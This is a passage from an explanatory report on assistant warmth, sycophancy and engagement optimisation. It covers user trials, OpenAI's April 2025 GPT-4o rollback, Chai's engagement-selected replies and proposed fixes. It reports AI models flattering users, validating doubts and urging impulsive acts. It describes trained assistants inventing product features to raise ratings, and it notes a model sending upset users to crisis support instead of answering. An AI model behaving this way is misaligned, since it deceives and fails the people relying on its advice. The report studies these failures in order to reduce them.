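The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. At the end, 44% of people chose to stay and say goodbye, but the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of people as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They considered only whether each person's estimated trend went up or down, so tiny changes counted as much as large ones. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For about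 every 23 people given the relationship-seeking AI, one more showed this pattern than would have otherwise.

Kirk and colleagues also found that making the model friendlier made it more sycophantic. As they turned the steering vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, although nobody had trained the vector to increase agreement. This result fits the experiments in which researchers trained models on warm replies. People in the trial may therefore have been reacting partly to flattery.

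One result from Kirk and colleagues conflicts with the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people felt better understood over time. The reason is unclear. Kirk and colleagues asked people weekly, instead of after each conversation, whether they felt understood, and combined this with how connected they felt to the AI. Their model also acted like a friend, while the sycophantic AI in the other trial mainly agreed with people. Perhaps people tire of a machine's friendliness sooner than its agreement.

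### Voice, loneliness and time spent

Warmth was not harmful in every trial. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

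After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The warmer, more engaging voice reduced dependence by 0.11 points on a five-point scale and the neutral voice by 0.07. Among heavy users these advantages shrank or disappeared, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. If anything, the warmer voice looked safer than the neutral one.

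The trial does not isolate the effect of warmth, however. The text version gave empathetic replies more often than either voice, and the instructions for the two voices changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. Adjusting for time spent also complicates the comparison, because the voice affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text.

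People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Either way, the correlation is a problem for developers who measure success by time spent, because long conversations will often come from people who are doing badly.

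Averaged across all groups, loneliness fell slightly during the month, but so did socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something other than the chatbots, such as the season, could have caused either change.

Favourable impressions of the chatbot were also linked to both better and worse outcomes. People who saw it as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it, as were those who trusted it more. But those who thought it could recognise and care about their troubles socialised slightly more. These correlations are exploratory, but they suggest that two questions that both seem to measure warmth can have opposite relationships with how much people socialise.

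### What an immediate rating misses

The relationship-seeking AI's advantage in appeal fell from 11 points to 4, so a rating collected straight after the first conversation would have overstated its lasting appeal nearly threefold. Collecting ratings later would have reduced the error but not removed it, because after 20 conversations people still found that AI more engaging, even though it had not improved their emotional or social health.

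The question's wording also matters. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the AI was, people gave the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions about the same score, and this hardly changed over the month. Asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment could therefore keep a developer from rewarding mere friendliness. It would help less against flattery, because people in the three-week trial found the sycophantic AI more helpful as well as more understanding. Neither question would measure the harm to someone like the baker's husband, who may never get an apology.

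## What happened when products were tuned to user approval and engagement

The researchers who ran these trials deliberately made their assistants agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally did much the same to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, and withdrew the new version within days. Chai Research, a smaller company, had already deliberately selected its chatbots' replies for engagement and measured how many more users came back.

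### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI already trained it on several reward signals, including whether its answers followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data.

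*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose among many candidate versions of ChatGPT. The company picked a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

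OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with each candidate, in what it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that some testers had felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Either way, the company followed the users' data over the testers' impressions.

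The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

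### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had added to the training, which tests it had run, and that it had released the model despite testers' doubts. It was confident that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, but it published no measurement of the increase.

The cause is less certain. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI suggested that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

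Several changes can together cause a problem that none of them causes alone. Suppose the primary signal scores the kind correction to the baker 2 points above the flattering answer, while the users' signal scores the flattery 3 points higher. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the users' signal, the correction leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. The table shows what happens if the developer gives users' ratings slightly more weight, or if better memory makes the flattery more personal and users like it more.

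| Weight of users' signal | Users' preference for flattery (points) | Overall lead of the correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.35 | 3 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 0.35 | 4 | −0.1 |

The correction still scores higher than the flattery after either change alone, so a developer who tested the changes separately would probably approve both, even though together they make the flattery score higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but the company did test many of its adjustments individually before combining them.

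It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. On 2 May, OpenAI described it as an additional reward signal. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it normally used thumbs ratings in teaching its models, and that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had used the ratings before in some other way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked, which is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI published.

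The new signal can't have caused all of the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and these included the restored version. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. The April update can't explain most of them, because it was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

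### Why the A/B test missed the problem

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether real users like a new model. It can catch a reward model that has misjudged their preferences, for example by learning to favour long answers that people find tedious. But it doesn't correct for users' own mistakes. If training on thumbs ratings teaches a model to flatter users, people in the A/B test will tend to like the flattery too, and the developer will take their approval as independent confirmation.

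The test can also make the problem worse, because choosing the candidate users like best is another way of optimising for approval. Training on users' approval probably made the model more flattering, and that approval then helped HH win the test. The daily return rate might have served as a separate check, but it was also higher for HH.

It is harder to explain why people liked HH in the test when so many complained after its release. Perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating after many answers. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority. And people who saw screenshots of other users' conversations had no reason to enjoy praise meant for someone else, such as praise for a plan to open a soggy cereal café.

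OpenAI's A/B tests could have revealed the fault if they had also measured something that doesn't depend on user approval, such as how often each version pointed out a serious flaw in a user's plan. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests lacked the right signals to detect the fault.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected replies for engagement. The researchers started with GPT-J 6B, a small language model fine-tuned on novels, and trained separate reward models on records of what users did after each reply.

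One reward model predicted whether the user would send another message, a second predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of asking for another, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. Engagement did not change the chatbot's own weights, so this was best-of-4 sampling, not reinforcement learning.

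The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users and, over 30 days, compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative increases, with margins of about 4.5 points either way. The effect is large for such a simple change. The reward models had only 124 million parameters and chose from only four replies.

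Conversation length and retention were only loosely related. The reward model designed to elicit another message produced the longest conversations but the smallest increase in retention. Some replies may prompt an answer without making people want to come back. Star ratings were even less useful. About 84% of rated replies received the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. A company that wants more engagement therefore has a reason to train on users' behaviour instead of their ratings.

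Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were accurate, or whether users became happier, lonelier or more dependent on the app. They also did not report what the winning replies had in common, so these may have been more flattering or just more entertaining. Return visits are reasonable evidence that people enjoyed an entertainment app, but much weaker evidence that an adviser gave them good advice. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users tended to be lonelier.

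The paper is unfinished, with placeholders where some numbers should be. Its abstract gives the increase in conversation length as up to 70%, but the highest figure in its results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. The researchers report the retention results more fully, but Chai has a commercial interest in them.

### When newer models seemed colder

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. A model can also seem cold and still flatter users. According to TechRadar, users at first found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic.

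OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes OpenAI's promise of small touches such as "Good question" and its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The article criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. Saying "Good question" is harmless when the question is good, but a model that opens every reply that way will sometimes give undeserved praise.

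By October Altman believed that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users could choose a personality, such as candid, quirky or friendly. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

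OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. GPT-4o was no longer the default and most people don't change their settings, so the small share doesn't show that few people had valued its warmth. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

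Such settings let someone who wants company have a friendlier assistant without imposing it on everyone else. They would be fairly safe if they changed only the tone, but when Kirk and colleagues steered a model towards friendliness, it also became more sycophantic. Developers therefore need to test the answers at every setting. OpenAI's announcement gave no accuracy or sycophancy results for each setting.

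Some people were still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months after its withdrawal, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights so that people could run it without relying on the company. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

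Warmth may not explain all of this loyalty. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that in November 2026 users mourned GPT-5.6 too and called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People may grow attached to whichever model they are used to. If so, complaints after an update are an unreliable guide to how warm an assistant should be, especially since users who like the new version have little reason to write in.

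### What OpenAI now says and measures

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Tracking returns is better than rewarding long conversations, since someone who gets a quick, correct answer may well come back. But users also returned more often to HH, so a rising return rate doesn't rule out flattery.

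OpenAI's guidelines had discouraged sycophancy even before the April update. In February 2025 The Decoder reported that, under the revised Model Spec, models were supposed to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. The rule was right, but OpenAI had no launch test to show whether the model followed it.

OpenAI has since published a broader test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 prompts, written with help from language models, to cover 225 parts of the guidelines, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement is expected because the guidelines changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The scores also reveal little about sycophancy in particular, because they cover everything from following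 instructions to writing style, with fewer than three prompts per part on average.

Since an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI has included tests of emotional reliance, or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's update, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous default model in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. The previous model complied with the policy on emotional reliance in 98.9% of messages, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 96.1%. Violations therefore rose from about 1% to 4% of messages, although OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test.

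The same models differed more clearly on self-harm, where compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. Yet when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The difficult conversations may exaggerate a problem that is rare in practice, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. OpenAI still used this trial better than the one in April 2025, because it looked for harmful responses and not just approval.

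The system card's table of contents has no entry for sycophancy. OpenAI's product announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), said that the model would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". It reported that answers with factual errors were 68% less common on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts, but gave no figure for unwarranted agreement. A model could make far fewer mistakes of its own and still fail to correct the baker's.

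OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) set the rule that models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Astra also scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. But user feedback still shapes the product. OpenAI said in its release notes that the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback.

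### A bad signal or bad checks?

The GPT-4o case can support the view that approval signals are inherently unsafe. Users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily visits all favoured a model that OpenAI soon judged harmful enough to withdraw. The company also had a commercial reason to trust these signals. Even after the rollback, it set a target for daily users while trying to make a safer model more appealing.

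Others could reasonably conclude that OpenAI took a useful signal, gave it too much weight and checked the result poorly. Thumbs-down ratings reveal failures, and OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the update. The problem was also fairly easy to detect, since staff noticed it by talking to the model and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B results looked good.

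The published facts fit the second view somewhat better, because they show obvious failures of checking and don't isolate the effect of the ratings. This is only modestly reassuring, since OpenAI released the model because users liked it, despite having a written guideline against sycophancy and experts who sensed a problem. A less obvious fault might have lasted much longer, especially if it affected only a small group, as in the experiments with simulated users.

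Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI weighted its reward signals, what the primary signal measured or how strongly users preferred HH. OpenAI's public accounts also don't make clear whether thumbs ratings still enter the reward signal, or with what weight. The most informative experiment would be to retrain the April model with the same data and changes but without the thumbs signal, then compare how often the two versions flatter people. Only OpenAI can run this experiment, and its accounts of the incident include no such comparison.

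## Fixes to measurement and what they have been shown to do

Developers can improve their measurements without knowing exactly how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the GPT-4o failure. Researchers have proposed changes at every stage, from the questions raters answer to the tests a model must pass before release. Some of these changes have worked in experiments, but nobody has yet tried others in training.

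### Rating warmth, correctness and usefulness separately

An annotator who gives each of the baker's three answers a single mark must decide privately how much weight to give a kind tone and how much to give the missing rent. If she gives separate marks, the flattering answer might get 5 for warmth, 1 for correctness and 1 for usefulness, while the kind correction gets 4, 5 and 5. The developer can then decide openly how much each mark counts.

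Separate marks help only if the person marking correctness can find the errors. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers were already marking factual errors separately, and the researchers had told them to look things up. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges were more forgiving of factual errors than of short answers or bad grammar. Scoring each quality separately made the language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements.

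An LLM judge is not a safe substitute for someone who can check the facts, either. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and concrete measures of alignment. To check the bakery plan, the developer needs an accountant, or at least an LLM judge given a worked answer that includes the rent.

Warmth is also hard to score. Shi and colleagues found that people use very different standards when rating a single answer for empathy, but tend to agree on which of two answers to the same question is more empathetic. It is therefore better to collect comparisons than scores out of five.

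Shi and colleagues then checked how often automatic methods picked the same answer as people. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people in 80% of pairs, and the best of their own small, purpose-built models in 78%. An automatic warmth score like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used matched people in only 31%, which is worse than guessing. The score measures whether wording suggests a close relationship, which is not quite the same as empathy, and answer length may also distort it. This result does not overturn the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues, because they also confirmed their models' warmth with human raters. But a developer who relied on the automatic score alone could easily reward the wrong answers.

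The main cost is paying experts, because checking medical or financial advice properly is much more expensive than collecting an ordinary comparison. People also rate more competent models as warmer. Having one group rate warmth and another check facts would reduce this problem. Usefulness is the hardest quality to judge, because neither group knows what the user will do with the answer.

### Removing style statistically

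A cheaper approach is to keep the single vote and estimate how much of it was due to style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ·(style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and γ is the weight that voters give to style. Li and colleagues used four features: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference between the two answers on each feature by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short.

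Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, which are closer to warmth. In the votes that Arena analysed, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

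#### A worked example

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, so its log-odds of winning are log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that its answers are one unit warmer than the rival's, and the regression estimates that each unit of warmth adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Against an equally warm rival, the model's log-odds would be 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095, so it would win 1 / (1 + exp(0.095)), or about 48%, of votes.

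This correction is right if warmth only attracted votes. But suppose the warmer answers were also more useful because they tended to ask what was worrying the user. If the pleasant tone added 0.3 to the log-odds of winning and the better questions added 0.2, a regression that measures only warmth will attribute the whole 0.5 to warmth. Subtracting only the 0.3 for tone leaves log-odds of 0.105, a win rate of about 53%, so subtracting the full 0.5 over-corrects and reverses the ranking. For someone whose dog has just died, the tone itself may be most of the help, in which case even subtracting the 0.3 is a mistake.

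The regression will instead underestimate how much voters like a warm tone if warmer answers tend to leave out corrections and voters sometimes notice the omissions and mark those answers down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and planned randomised trials to separate style from quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French chatbot arena, similarly warns that the adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill".

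Style control is a poor defence against sycophancy. Arena's tone classifier is instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it can't distinguish deserved praise from flattery. In the tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people they were right affected them just as much in a neutral style as in a warm one. Style control would not lower the score of a model that calmly endorsed the baker's budget.

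These projects also adjusted rankings of finished models, not a reward signal. A developer could fit the style term while training a reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. This would take almost no extra work, but the leaderboard results don't show whether it would make the assistant more helpful.

### Auditing and reweighting preference data

A developer who wants to reduce unwarranted agreement can use a judge that checks the user's claim, such as the validity-aware grader, to sort preference data by whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using the results to give more weight to comparisons in which the user needed correcting, or to collect new comparisons from a more representative group of raters.

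For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees. In 800 pairs the user was right, and raters chose the agreeing answer 70% of the time. In the other 200 the user was wrong, and raters chose it 45% of the time. A reward model that can't tell these cases apart will learn that agreement wins 65% of the time, so it will score agreeing answers about 0.62 points higher.

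If the developer gives both groups the same total weight, agreement wins 57.5% of the time and its advantage falls to about 0.30 points. To remove the advantage entirely, each pair with a mistaken user would need 16 times the weight of the others. The result would then depend heavily on 200 comparisons, and the model might challenge users who were right. A better solution is a reward model that can detect when the user is wrong, since raters in this example preferred corrections in those cases.

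Reweighting can't help if raters also prefer agreement when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, this preference was especially strong for mistaken moral claims, so giving those comparisons more weight would teach the model to flatter more. The developer would need new raters. The raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement on such claims, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that recruitment or instructions can change this preference.

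Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on reweighted data, so the evidence for auditing is much better than the evidence for acting on the audit. Heavy reweighting would also amplify the automated judge's mistakes.

Developers may also be wrong to concentrate on preference data. Most of the sycophancy in the open models was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends selecting better data for every stage, starting with pretraining. A developer could use the same judge to remove flattering replies from the SFT examples, which the model would otherwise learn to imitate directly.

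### Waiting for the consequences

An immediate rating of advice is partly a prediction about how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Flattery, for example, can make a plan seem more likely to succeed, but it can't raise the plan's actual expected value. Suppose a successful bakery is worth +1 to the baker and a failed one −1. If flattery convinces her that she has a 90% chance of success, the plan seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If the real chance is 20%, the plan is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

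*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters learn the outcome of a conversation before rating it. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them just to collect data is ethically doubtful, so the researchers simulated them. A language model playing the user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, another model call generates the outcome, and the simulated user then rates the conversation. The outcome must not depend on the assistant's claims, or the assistant could improve its rating by describing a bad product as a good one.

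The main test of the method used a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A purchase that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product. With ordinary immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while this measure of true utility fell. The trained assistant claimed, for instance, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

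The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the assistant straight after the conversation and again after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
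| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the model that served people better. The differences in the other three rows are much too large to be due to chance.

This is impressive evidence for a narrow case. The researchers gave participants their requirements, the assistant's replies were written in advance, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact. Training on shopping also improved the model's results on general tests of truthfulness. However, its score on a sycophancy test fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%, while the other version's rose to 70.0%.

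Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the assistant's words can't change the simulated outcome. But an inaccurate simulator can reward bad advice. If it leaves out the rent, as the baker did, it will predict that the bakery thrives, and the flattering answer will get a high rating in hindsight too.

#### Measuring real outcomes

Measuring real outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes take time to appear and depend on many things besides the assistant. A developer could ask users a month later whether the assistant's advice worked, but those who reply may be unrepresentative, and people who quit their jobs on that advice may not want to admit it was a mistake.

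Using real outcomes to choose between finished versions is more practical, as Kirk and colleagues did when they measured emotional health at the end of a month. A developer needs about 1,600 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Recruiting that many is much harder for a university than for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

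### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

Instead of changing the ratings, a developer can subtract an estimate of sycophancy from the reward:

new reward = R − λ·S

Here R is the original reward, S is the sycophancy score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) obtained S by training a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between answers as the original reward did, which kept the original reward dominant.

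In the main test, a language model commented on each of 300 poems three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with the user saying they liked the poem, and once with the user saying they disliked it. The model wrote up to 32 drafts of each comment, and the reward was used to select one. If the comments were more positive than the no-opinion version for 85% of poems when the user said they liked them and 25% when the user said they disliked them, the "positivity gap" would be 60 points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap close to zero.

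As the model chose from more drafts, the gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty. However, the researchers did not measure whether the comments remained useful, and they tested selection among drafts but not reinforcement learning, which gives a model more opportunity to exploit the probe's errors. They warn that probes can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction depends on an agreement detector with the same weakness.

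#### A reward that needs no answer key

A more recent method avoids having to recognise sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule devised for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The model answers the same question many times, and each time it also predicts how often it will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than predicted:

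information score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose a user insists that a true statement is false. If 60% of the model's answers say "true", but with every answer the model predicted that only 45% would, then "true" scores log(0.60/0.45), or about +0.29. "False" makes up 40% of answers when 55% was predicted, so it scores about −0.32. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group of answers, giving in to the user gets a lower average reward than answering honestly.

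On their true/false test, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were about as good as those of two methods that train on known correct answers, and better than those of a third such method. The method needs much more computation because the model has to answer each question many times.

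The method reinforces the answers a model already tends to give, so it could also make the model stick to wrong ones. The developer should therefore check that the model still changes its answer when a user correctly disputes it. The test used questions with two possible answers, and it is unclear how to apply the score to open-ended responses, such as a page of advice about a bakery.

### Teaching kind corrections

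Penalties discourage flattery but don't show a model what to write instead. The obvious remedy is to train it on examples of warm disagreement, such as the kind correction to the baker. In Cheng and colleagues' tone experiment, a warm tone seemed to remove most of raters' preference for hearing that they were right, which gives some reason to expect that raters would accept such answers.

The closest test is the experiment in which Shi and colleagues matched the training examples to the tests. In the version with varied tones, they used about 700 examples to train the model to respond firmly to sycophancy prompts. Llama 3.1 8B then avoided the sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, and its score on counselling questions rose slightly, from 3.47 to 3.57. However, the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time, and its score on a programming test fell from 43% to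 32%.

The version that was warm throughout came closer to being both warm and accurate. For Llama and the DeepSeek model, scores on mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and medical multiple-choice questions stayed within two points of the originals, while counselling scores rose by about 0.1. But this version made the models less honest under pressure. The third model, Qwen3 8B, scored lower on counselling in both versions.

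Neither version tested warm disagreement exactly. One taught firmness when users were wrong, and the other applied a general instruction to be warm, which could have softened the corrections. A better test would compare separate models trained on kind corrections, curt corrections and flattering answers to the same mistaken users.

Such training may also not carry over to new subjects. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment in which Wei and colleagues trained models on examples where the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions about language research, which were similar to those used in training, but questions about politics and philosophy showed no comparable improvement. A developer would therefore need kind corrections on many subjects, written by people who know what needs correcting.

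#### Rewarding warmth only in correct answers

A developer could also reward warmth only when the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and warmth earns 1.5 points multiplied by a warmth score from 0 to 1. If the developer adds these together, a wrong answer with the highest warmth score gets 1.5, while a curt correction with a warmth score of 0.1 gets 1.15. Under the conditional rule, the wrong answer gets nothing and the curt correction still gets 1.15. A kind correction with a warmth score of 0.8 gets 2.2 under either rule. But if a model hasn't yet learned to write kind corrections, only the conditional rule rewards it more for the curt correction than for the warm wrong answer.

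"Correct" is hard to define. "Congratulations, I hope the opening goes well" contains no false statement, so it might pass a fact-checker and receive the full reward for warmth. The checker has to assess whether the answer includes the correction the user needed.

Shi and colleagues recommend that future work use rewards that combine empathy and correctness. The conditional rule is promising, but their experiments did not test it.

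### Testing for sycophancy before launch

Developers can test a model before releasing it, whatever training method they use, and OpenAI promised to do so after the GPT-4o rollback. The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues are a good starting point because they detected a loss of accuracy that standard benchmarks had mostly missed. Developers can add personal remarks and wrong beliefs to ordinary questions in the same way, then compare error rates.

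Yao and colleagues show that a model may defer to a wrong claim in the first message but hold its ground when the user objects later, or the reverse, so developers should test both. They also include questions that the model gets wrong and suggestions that are right, which can reveal whether a model has learned to judge claims or merely to ignore them.

Emotional test messages need similar variety. Shi and colleagues added sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to 1,664 questions, either before or after the question. They tested two original models and two trained versions of each. Adding emotion made all six models more honest under pressure, by 5 to 24 points, but made five of them worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama's medical score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred upset users to crisis support instead of answering.

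For the Llama version with varied tones, honesty improved by 37 points when the emotional remark came after the question but by only 12 when it came before. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that sadness made warm models less accurate, so a developer can't assume that testing with one emotional template will reveal the problem in every model.

Such tests require few resources. With 500 questions and an error rate of about 10%, a rise of seven percentage points would be clearly larger than chance variation. A broad test with two or three prompts per rule could not detect a change of that size on any one rule.

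A developer also has to decide what counts as failing. Requiring only that a new model be no worse than the last one may preserve an existing problem. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so it would have been a poor standard. A fixed limit is better, although someone has to choose it.

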